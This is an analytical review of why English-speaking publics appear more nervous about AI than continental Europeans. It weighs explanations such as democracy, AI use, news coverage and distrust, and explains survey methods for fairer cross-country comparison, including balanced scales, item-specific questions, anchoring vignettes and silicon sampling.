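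Economic pessimism about AI seems strong in the two largest English-speaking countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were the most likely of 32 publics in 2026 to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. They may also have seen less benefit, since 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62%. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, the British net score for AI's effect on jobs was −36, and only 14% of Britons expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens.

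Respondents in India, another of the four, were optimistic, but 27% of them also named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers in the next decade. The Indian sample was unusual, however, because 77% of it had a degree.

### Democracy and acceptance of AI

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) asked whether people in less democratic countries accept AI more readily. They compared national averages from the Melbourne survey of 48,340 adults with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10.

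People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI and trusted it less. Before adjusting for other factors, each extra point on the democracy index went with a 0.133-point lower acceptance score. Adjusting for national differences in age, sex, education, income and knowledge of AI reduced this to 0.046 points. After adjustment, the link was still statistically significant for acceptance and for how trustworthy people thought AI was, but not for trust in AI. Accounting for the index also reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35–40%.

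Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them and demand fewer explanations from machines, or that people come to defend whatever institutions they have. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian countries hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The pattern held when the researchers excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017. Those scores predate the AI boom, so AI's effects on politics cannot have produced the pattern.

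The result does little to explain why the Anglosphere differs from continental Europe. Both groups consist almost entirely of democracies, and with all the controls, a score 2 points higher on the index would lower acceptance by only about 0.1 points. The direction is also wrong for the United States, which the index has classed as a "flawed" democracy since 2016. By this reasoning, Americans should be more accepting. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries by Pham and colleagues that found a more positive attitude to AI in flawed democracies than in full ones.

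### Why some thirty countries cannot establish a cause

With 30 countries, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.36, in either direction, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Chance will produce one that large about one time in 20. There are hundreds of national statistics, and a researcher who tries 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Estimates of genuine correlations are also imprecise. The −0.44 for senior salaries, from 37 countries, is compatible with a true value from about −0.67 to −0.14.

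National characteristics are also correlated with one another. Rich countries tend to be more democratic and to have older, better-educated populations, and their people may be less inclined to agree with survey statements. Researchers try to separate these factors by adding controls, but the number of countries limits how many they can add. The fullest model in Kiss and Rosa-García's democracy study estimates the effects of 11 characteristics from 47 countries, about four countries for each. They warn that the sample is too small for many controls and that their results show correlations, not causes.

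The direction of influence is also often unclear. Low trust in regulators could make people nervous about AI, but people who are nervous about AI could also conclude that no government will control it.

Countries are also not independent cases, which is a particular problem for the Anglosphere. The six countries share a language, a history of migration, much of their news and entertainment, and a common-law tradition. Any feature that all six have and the continent lacks will correlate with nervousness as well as any other. Common law, for example, fits the gap as well as news coverage does, so for choosing between such explanations, 15 Western countries are closer to two observations than 15.

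Researchers can learn more by following the same countries over time, to see whether nervousness falls where trust rises, or by running experiments within countries. An experiment can show that a factor affects people's attitudes, but not that it caused the difference between two countries.

### Familiarity with AI

People who use AI are usually less worried about it, so countries where fewer people use it might be expected to be warier. A study led by Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter can partly test this. For the study, in spring 2025, YouGov asked more than 11,000 adults in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain whether generative AI, such as ChatGPT, was an opportunity for their job security, a threat to it, or both. About a third gave each answer.

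The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports much the same divides in all eight countries. In every country, people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see AI as a threat, and in most countries women were more likely than men to see it that way. In Britain, 58% of people who called themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. The widest divide in every country was between people who use AI and people who don't.

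| | Non-users who see a threat, % | Users who see a threat, % |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 48 | 21 |
| Hungary | 29 | 16 |

These figures can be used to roughly separate differences due to the make-up of populations from those that remain, as Jungherr and colleagues did for military AI. If half the people in both countries used generative AI, about 35% of Britons and 23% of Hungarians would see a threat. That 12-point gap cannot come from different rates of use, because British users and non-users are each more worried than their Hungarian counterparts.

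Britain does not differ much from the other seven countries, though. In Britain, 41% of women and 34% of men saw a threat, so the national figure is between the two, only a little above the average of about a third. The difference from Germany is larger, since University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports a German figure of 26%. A modest gap on personal job security is consistent with YouGov's finding that worry about one's own job did not separate the English-speaking countries from the others.

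The Exeter survey cannot show whether using AI makes people less afraid or whether fearful people avoid it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested this by giving some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain direct experience of generative AI. Those people became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own prospects, although they also showed more support for progressive social policies. So using AI can probably improve attitudes to it, at least for a while.

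#### Americans and Germans

A larger share of Americans than Germans use AI, but Americans are also more worried about it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people calmer. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans online in March 2024 and found that 11% of the Americans and 27% of the Germans never used AI applications. The paper also cites surveys of the general population from later that year, in which 33% of Americans and 25% of Germans had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Americans are far more nervous about AI than Germans in the Ipsos surveys and more concerned in Pew's.

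The study itself was about something other than nervousness. People rated from 1 to 7 how important four features were when they chose an AI service:

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

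Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the higher American ratings to Americans being more involved with AI and having thought more about what they want from it. Opinions depended much more on AI use in Germany than in the United States, and the gap between the countries was smaller among frequent users.

Part of the difference may come from the samples. The Americans belonged to Prolific, a platform whose members regularly answer researchers' surveys for pay, while the Germans came from the panel company Bilendi. A general American tendency to choose higher numbers seems unlikely to explain the difference, because the Americans' rating for positive social values was not clearly higher after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Wanting safeguards is also different from fearing AI, since a contented user may want them as much as a sceptic does.

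### From national averages to individual people

Use of AI goes with less worry among Britons, but between the United States and Germany more use goes with more worry. These findings do not contradict each other. Here are three invented countries:

| Country | Use AI, % | Users who are worried, % | Non-users who are worried, % | Everyone who is worried, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 | 55 | 49 |
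| B | 45 | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 75 | 63 |

In each country, users are 20 points less worried than non-users. But across countries, worry rises by 7 points for every 15-point rise in use, a correlation of exactly 1. A reader who saw only the second and last columns would conclude that using AI makes people worry. Something else must have raised both figures in country C, such as constant news about AI that made people curious and alarmed.

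The mistake matters to anyone who wants to change opinion. If using AI really lowers worry by 20 points, persuading another 10% of people in country C to use it would reduce worry there from 63% to 61%. The line through the three national figures instead predicts a rise of almost 5 points.

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring how individuals behave from the averages of their groups. The reverse inference, from individuals to countries, is just as unsafe. A pattern found among individuals may also differ from one country to another. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search company Indeed, found that American users of generative AI expected it to replace a share of jobs about 5 percentage points higher than non-users did. It found no such difference in Japan.

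#### Optimism about science

*Conditional Values*, by Sam Flanders and Melati Nungsari, analyses the answers of 40,960 people in 24 national samples from the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks people in many countries about their beliefs. One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and 57% of those who chose an answer said good.

A model used people's answers to hundreds of other questions to predict whether they viewed AI favourably. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, it correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better. In 20 of the 24 countries, this was regularly among the ten most useful questions. Without it, the model's success rate fell only to about 75%, because related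 questions provided much of the same information.

The relation between optimism about science and favourable views of AI does not hold between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 samples into three groups by their general values, leaving out the question about AI. The group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the least optimistic about science but had the most favourable view of AI, at 66%, compared with 61% in the most secular group and 57% in the third.

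| Group | Effect of a typical step up in science optimism on favourable views of AI |
|---|---|
| Most secular (includes the United States, Canada, Greece, Slovakia and Sweden) | +14 points |
| Mixed (includes Kenya, Malaysia, Peru and South Africa) | +8 points |
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco | Slightly negative, too uncertain to interpret |

A typical step here is one standard deviation. In most countries, faith in science goes with more favourable views of AI, although the national averages alone might suggest the opposite. The 66% also leaves out people who had never heard of AI. Among respondents who either gave a view or said they had not heard of it, these people made up about 17% in the first four countries and 6% in the most secular group. If they had formed an opinion, it might have been less favourable.

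General values seem to explain little about who likes AI. Flanders and Nungsari also grouped all the respondents into 11 types by their beliefs and social positions. The share of people with favourable views ranged from 49% to 62% across the types, but a person's type accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in answers, less than the 5–7% that nationality accounted for in the ISSP's questions.

The analysis includes only two Anglosphere countries, the United States and Canada, which is too few to test the gap properly. It places both in the same group as all four continental European samples (Greece, Slovakia, Sweden and Andorra), so North Americans do not look like a separate group on broad values.

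### Explanations specific to English-speaking countries

#### Jobs at risk

The threat to jobs does not seem to be the main reason attitudes to AI differ between countries. Economists often point out that generative AI can do much of the office and service work on which rich countries depend, and people in English-speaking countries would have more to fear if they had more of this work or less protection against dismissal. However, workers' fear for their own jobs is not especially high in those countries, and it does not match what has happened to jobs.

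Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, whether or not they used it at work. They also compared occupations more and less exposed to the technology, and found no statistically significant response to its spread in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed ones. The survey covered only American workers, so it does not show whether Germans or Italians misjudge the risk in the same way.

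English speakers stand out more when the question is about their country. YouGov found the widest disagreement between countries over AI's effect on job security in general, which Britons rated very negatively and Italians and Spaniards slightly positively. People know their own jobs firsthand, but they learn about the national job market mostly from the news and other people.

#### News coverage

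This makes media coverage a plausible explanation. People in the six countries read and watch much of the same material, so a surge of alarming stories about AI could reach all of them at once. This shared coverage would explain why people in Ireland and New Zealand are about as nervous as Americans, although their economies and politics differ.

Researchers have hardly tested whether news coverage helps explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and named media narratives among the influences on those attitudes. But only 3.2% of the studies, about eight, analysed news coverage, and only about a tenth compared countries. More than a quarter were about the United States.

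Polls give mixed hints about whether English-language media coverage makes people more worried about AI. English is widely understood in Sweden and the Netherlands, so the media explanation predicts more worry there than elsewhere on the continent. Swedes were the most nervous of the continental publics in Ipsos's 2026 survey but among the least concerned in Pew's, and the Dutch did not stand out in either. In Pew's survey, the gap between the English-speaking and continental countries was widest among people under 35. Young Europeans generally know English best, so if English-language coverage were the cause, the gap should have been narrowest among them.

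A proper test would measure how alarming AI coverage was in each country over several years and check whether opinion changed after coverage did. Coverage may also follow opinion, since editors publish what their readers already worry about.

#### A general pessimism

Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez of Ipsos argue that Americans are negative about AI because it has arrived amid widespread distrust and feeds the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". They do not think the negativity is mainly about technology, since most Americans cannot imagine life without it.

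If such distrust explained the Anglosphere gap, English speakers should also give more negative answers to questions unrelated to AI. In its 2025 survey, Ipsos asked one such question, whether people trust others not to discriminate or show bias. On average, 37% did in Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States, compared with 40% in the ten continental countries. Trust was lowest in Sweden (22%) and the Netherlands (25%). English speakers therefore don't seem to think much worse of others than continental Europeans do, though one question cannot settle the matter, and distrust of the economic system may well differ from distrust of other people.

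Low trust in people might make AI look better, because people judge a machine partly against whoever would otherwise do the job. Stoeckel's team ran an experiment on this in the same eight countries. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who first considered decisions by algorithms became more alert to human bias. People who first considered that human recruiters might discriminate worried less about discrimination by AI.

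Ipsos also asked the same question about AI. In the English-speaking countries, 39% trusted AI not to discriminate and 37% trusted people not to. The gap was wider on the continent, where 46% trusted AI and 40% trusted people. Poland had by far the largest gap, with 58% trusting AI and 33% trusting people, and it was also the least nervous about AI of the ten continental countries. But Italians, the next least nervous, trusted people (59%) slightly more than AI (57%).

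## Question designs and checks that make comparisons fairer

Researchers need a sound measure of how much more nervous English speakers are about AI before they can say whether trust, income or news coverage causes the difference. Survey methodologists have developed several methods for this, some that change the questionnaire and others that adjust the answers afterwards. AI pollsters have used only a few of these methods.

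### Balanced sets of statements

In a balanced set, half the statements are favourable and half unfavourable, so a habit of agreeing cancels out, as Baumgartner and Steenkamp found. The researcher reverses the scores on the unfavourable statements before averaging. A neutral person who answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 then averages 3, the neutral score.

Balancing positive and negative statements cancels out people's habit of agreeing only if the habit raises agreement with both kinds equally. Psychologists' scales often come close to this design. The ATTARI-12 scale, whose German version appears in *Hybrid Panels* (2026), mixes statements such as "AI will make the world better" with reversed ones such as "I have strong negative emotions towards AI".

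Among the cross-country surveys, Jungherr and colleagues' study of military AI comes closest to a balanced design, since it put four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks to people in nine countries. They reported the two sets separately, but the published averages can be combined into a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more positive. Germany, Italy and Spain score 3.7, the United States 3.6, Britain and Finland 3.5 and France 3.4. The two English-speaking countries average 3.56 and the five continental ones 3.61, which is almost the same. Britons and Americans gave higher ratings than continental Europeans to both the risk and the benefit statements, and these differences mostly cancel in the combined score.

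The gap on risks may have come mostly from a habit of choosing high numbers, or more Britons and Americans may have mixed feelings, which a single balanced score hides.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, raise two other objections to balancing positive and negative statements. Balancing places people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, though there is no reason to think they belong there. Negative statements are also harder to answer. In an experiment in 14 countries, some people rated the statement that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and others rated the same statement with "rarely". Answers to the "rarely" version contained more random error.

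### Questions with their own answer scale

Saris and colleagues prefer to drop agree-disagree questions altogether. A pollster can ask how nervous AI makes people, offering the answers "not at all", "slightly", "fairly" and "very", instead of asking whether they agree that it makes them nervous. Methodologists call this an item-specific scale because the answer options are written for that particular question.

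Asking people directly how nervous AI makes them saves them a step. To answer Ipsos's statement, they have to work out that it is about degrees of nervousness, decide how nervous they are, and then convert that into a degree of agreement. The conversion can go wrong, because someone may disagree that AI makes them nervous when they are calm, when they feel nothing either way, or when they are terrified and find "nervous" too weak a word. A direct question also prevents people from agreeing out of habit, because no answer says "agree".

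Saris and colleagues tested this in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of random samples in many European countries. They judged each question by its quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in the opinion itself and not from random error or from the way people handle the format. One experiment, in 23 countries, asked whether the country should let in more immigrants of various kinds. The average quality of the three questions was:

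| | Own scale ("allow many" to "allow none") | Five-step agreement scale |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Germany | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| All 23 countries | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Part of that difference may come from question order, because everyone answered the own-scale version first. When a random third of the sample answered that version again at the end of the interview, its average quality was 0.76, still far above the agreement scale. In another experiment on immigration, adding steps to the agreement scale lowered quality from about 0.45 with five steps to 0.27 with eleven.

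Item-specific questions did not always do better. In Belgium, statements about people's own jobs, rated from "not at all true" to "very true", did better than item-specific questions. The item-specific question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients did badly in most countries, probably because few people know the answer. The same problem could affect questions about AI, since many people don't know which products use it.

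Quality describes how well a question distinguishes between people within a country. A question could do this equally well in Germany and Britain and still give one country too high an average, so these trials don't prove that item-specific questions make national averages comparable. The argument that they do is based on the removal of acquiescence. Translators still need equivalents for "fairly" and "very", and too strong a word for "nervous" distorts answers as much as it does in agree-disagree questions.

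AI surveys have used this remedy more than any other. Pew's choice between concern and excitement, the ISSP's scale from "very worried" to "not at all worried" and YouGov's question about benefits and drawbacks all avoid asking respondents whether they agree with a statement. Gallup's separate yes/no questions about each emotion do too, though respondents can still say yes out of habit. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that, outside AI, the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, has rewritten questions in this way.

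Ipsos has kept the agreement format for a good reason, since a new question would break a series that began in 2021. Saris and colleagues accept that a long-running survey may have to keep its old format, and suggest adding experiments that measure how well that format works. Ipsos could give a random half of each national sample an item-specific version for one year to estimate how much of the gap between Britain and Germany depends on the format.

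### Correcting for measurement quality

The same experiments let researchers correct for poor questions after the survey. To estimate a question's quality, they have to ask people about the same opinion in more than one way. The European Social Survey asks the versions about an hour apart, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. A full design needs three versions of each question, but answering all three would be tedious, so each person answers only two and the researchers combine the results from randomly assigned groups.

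Saris and colleagues' model splits quality into two parts. Reliability is the share of variation that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remainder that comes from the opinion, and the rest, 1 − validity, is the method effect, which comes from each person's own way of using the scale. If two questions share a format and are equally good, then:

observed correlation = reliability × (validity × real correlation + method effect)

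The five-step agreement scales on immigration had an average reliability of about 0.8 and validity of about 0.6. Suppose statements about AI are no better, and the true correlation between nervousness and excitement is −0.5, meaning that nervous people tend not to be excited. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × (0.6 × −0.5 + 0.4) = 0.08, so the two feelings would look unrelated. A researcher who knows the reliability and validity can reverse the formula to recover the true correlation.

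Comparisons between countries need the correction when quality differs. For the agreement scales on immigration, quality averaged 0.53 in Germany but only 0.29 in the Netherlands. Suppose worry about AI were measured with these levels of quality and had a real correlation of 0.30 with age in both countries. Age involves no rating scale, so the observed correlation is the real one multiplied by the square root of the quality, which gives 0.22 in Germany and 0.16 in the Netherlands. Without the correction, a reader might wrongly conclude that worry about AI is less strongly related to age in the Netherlands.

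Quality concerns only differences within a country, so the correction does not adjust national averages and would not help rank countries by nervousness. No international poll on AI seems to have published quality estimates of this kind.

### Centring each person's answers

Centring adjusts answers without needing new questions. The analyst subtracts each person's average answer from all their answers. Harzing and colleagues warn about this kind of standardising, which may remove real worry along with answering habits.

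The danger is greater in an AI questionnaire than in a long list on unrelated topics. Ipsos's national percentages for 2026 show how much the result depends on the choice of statements:

| Statements used for the average | British–German gap on "nervous", points |
|---|---|
| No centring | 21 |
| Nervous, excited | 14.5 |
| Nervous, excited, more benefits than drawbacks | 16 |
| Nervous, excited, and an imaginary second worry statement with the same results as "nervous" | 10 |

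With one negative and one positive statement, centring gives the same answer as the formula that separates acquiescence from attitude. Adding another worry statement cuts the gap to 10 points, even though no one's opinion has changed. This happens because the British average now includes more real worry, which centring subtracts. Centring is therefore safe only when the list of statements is balanced or very mixed. The AI polls publish uncentred percentages, which is probably the better choice because they ask about so few statements.

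### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everyone rates the same person, so any systematic differences in these ratings show differences in how people use the scale, and researchers can use them to adjust the self-ratings.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004, *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*) tried vignettes in China and Mexico with a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The answer options ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The vignettes described five people without clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who looks likely to win and has promised to deal with the problem. Moses, who has the least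 say, cannot vote, thinks no one in government cares and suffers in silence.

On the plain question, Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and the Chinese could not. Adjusting for the vignettes reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's, and Chinese respondents counted much less influence as "some say" than Mexicans did. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education, the adjustment changed the gap from 0.67 standard deviations in China's favour to 0.36 in Mexico's. The samples were small and came from two Chinese provinces (430 people) and three Mexican ones (551), so the result describes those provinces better than the two countries.

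King and colleagues also tested the method on a question whose answers they could check. They asked people in China and Slovakia how well they could recognise someone across the road, added vignettes, and gave half of the sample an eye test. The uncorrected answers showed no difference between the countries, but the eye test and the vignette-corrected answers both showed that the Chinese respondents had clearly worse sight. There is no comparable test for checking answers about worry over AI.

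#### An invented example for AI

Everything in this example is invented. A survey in two countries asks "How worried are you about AI?" and then puts the same question about three people:

- Nina uses a chatbot for recipes and otherwise never thinks about AI.
- Tom reads about AI in the news and sometimes wonders whether it will affect his job, but he soon turns to other things.
- Sara lies awake most nights thinking about what AI will do to her work and her children.

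People in Country A typically call Nina slightly worried, Tom somewhat worried and Sara extremely worried. People in Country B use strong words more sparingly and rate each of the three one step lower. For simplicity, suppose that everyone in a country rates the vignettes identically. The table shows how people rate themselves and where that puts them relative to Nina, Tom and Sara.

| Self-rating | Country A, % | Position in A | Country B, % | Position in B |
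|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all worried | 8 | Below Nina | 20 | Level with Nina |
| Slightly worried | 14 | Level with Nina | 27 | Level with Tom |
| Somewhat worried | 18 | Level with Tom | 33 | Between Tom and Sara |
| Very worried | 35 | Between Tom and Sara | 15 | Level with Sara |
| Extremely worried | 25 | Level with Sara | 5 | Above Sara |

A poll reporting the share of people "very" or "extremely" worried would show 60% in Country A and 20% in Country B. Measured against the vignettes, 60% of people in Country A and 53% in Country B are more worried than Tom, while 25% in A and 20% in B are at least as worried as Sara. Country A is still more worried, but by 5 to 7 percentage points instead of 40.

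In a real survey the analyst does this for each person. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from below the lowest to above the highest, and in general the number of positions is twice the number of vignettes, plus one. People who rate two vignettes the same, or put them in an unexpected order, get a range of positions instead of one.

#### What vignettes assume

The method assumes that people use the scale for themselves in the same way as for the imaginary people. This would fail if respondents thought their own worries reasonable and other people's exaggerated, and so called themselves "somewhat" worried but Tom "very" worried when both felt the same. The method also assumes that people understand each vignette in the same way everywhere. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 km, but in tests some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought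 that anyone who would consider running so far must be odd, or even mentally ill. Tom's thoughts about his job could likewise seem idle in a country where workers are hard to dismiss but worrying in one where dismissal is easy.

Vignettes would fix some translation problems with the Ipsos statement but not others. If a language's word for "nervous" is only stronger than the English one, people will apply it less readily to both themselves and Sara, so comparing the two answers removes the difference. But if Italians take *nervoso* to mean "irritable", they will be judging whether Sara is irritable, and the correction will fail.

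Cost is the main practical objection, since every vignette adds a question. King and colleagues usually wrote five to seven but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave most of the benefit. With their statistical model, pollsters can also show the vignettes to only part of the sample. No cross-country poll about AI appears to have used vignettes, though asking a quarter of respondents three extra questions would be a modest expense for a company that already interviews 23,000 people.

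### Simulated respondents

Some researchers hope to avoid much of the cost of surveys by asking a language model to answer as a particular person would, a method known as silicon sampling. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) applies it to attitudes to AI, using a 2024 Eurobarometer survey as the benchmark. The results for comparing countries are discouraging so far. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) gave two small open-weight models the profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers with the real ones, on 42 questions in 30 countries. When one model was given only a person's age and sex, its national averages had no correlation with the true ones (a median of −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised this to 0.52, and further details about the person brought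 no consistent gain. Within a country, the simulated answers had almost no relation to what the individuals had said. Averaging the results of neighbouring countries estimated national levels with about a third of the error. Newer and larger models may do better, and none of the questions was about AI. But a model that answers from common assumptions about a country is a poor check on the Anglosphere pattern, because the pattern has been in the news since 2023 and the model may repeat it.

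### Checking one headline

In Ipsos's 2026 figures, Britons are more nervous about AI than Germans, at 62% against 41%. A reader can test this comparison using only published material.

The English statement is "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and the German one ends "machen mich nervös". Both are about products and services, so the headline's "about AI" is a little too broad. *Nervös* is closer in meaning to "restless" than "nervous" is, and the German label for mild disagreement is softer than the English one, so the German figure may be too low, by an amount nobody has measured.

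**Don't knows.** On average, 7% of people in the English-speaking countries and 8% in the continental ones took neither side. If 7% of Britons were undecided, 67% of those with a view were nervous. For the same share of Germans with a view to be nervous, 38% of Germans would have to be undecided, which is unlikely given the continental average of 8%.

**Sampling error.** Even with only 500 people in each country, the margin for the difference would be about 7 points. The gap is 21.

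An item worded the opposite way can test whether Britons simply agree more readily than Germans. If they did, they would also agree more often that AI excites them, but they agree less often, at 29% against 37% in Germany. This gap is in the same direction as the headline gap but less than half its size, and the estimate that allows for acquiescence puts the difference in attitude at 14 or 15 points. The two countries are almost level on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, at 38% in Britain and 37% in Germany.

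The nervousness gap was 20 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025, so the 2026 result was not a one-off. Opinion on benefits is less steady. In Ipsos's series, the share of Germans who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 49% to 37% in one year, a drop three times the 4-point gap between the English-speaking and continental averages on that item. The drop ended Germany's lead over Britain and, although Germany is only one of nine continental countries, lowered the continental average by 1.3 points. Comparisons of the two groups on benefits should therefore use an average of several years, or at least check several years.

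Pew Research Center asked its own question by telephone in both countries in 2025, so a difference in survey mode cannot explain its result. The table shows this result alongside the others.

| Survey and question | Britain, % | Germany, % | Britain more negative by, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026, AI products make me nervous | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Ipsos 2026, AI products make me excited | 29 | 37 | 8 |
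| Ipsos 2026, more benefits than drawbacks | 38 | 37 | −1 |
| Pew 2025, more concerned than excited | 39 | 29 | 10 |
| YouGov 2025, more drawbacks than benefits | 31 | 24 | 7 |
| Ipsos 2024, afraid of AI's impact on the world | 69 | 62 | 7 |
| Ipsos 2024, afraid of its impact on self and family | 52 | 50 | 2 |

Britons come out as the warier public on six of the seven questions, so the headline is probably right about the direction. But the 21-point gap on the nervousness question is roughly double the difference that other wordings suggest, since no other question gives a gap much over 10.

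National polls are no substitute for this sort of comparison. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, found that 69% of Germans saw AI as more of an opportunity and 27% as more of a danger. An Opinium survey carried out in April 2026 and published by King's College London found the British public more negative than positive, with many people undecided. These results make the two countries look like opposites, but Bitkom asked people to choose between opportunity and danger. In Pew's survey, which had a middle answer, 53% of Germans said they were equally concerned and excited. Many of the Germans who chose "opportunity" may have been as ambivalent as the undecided Britons.
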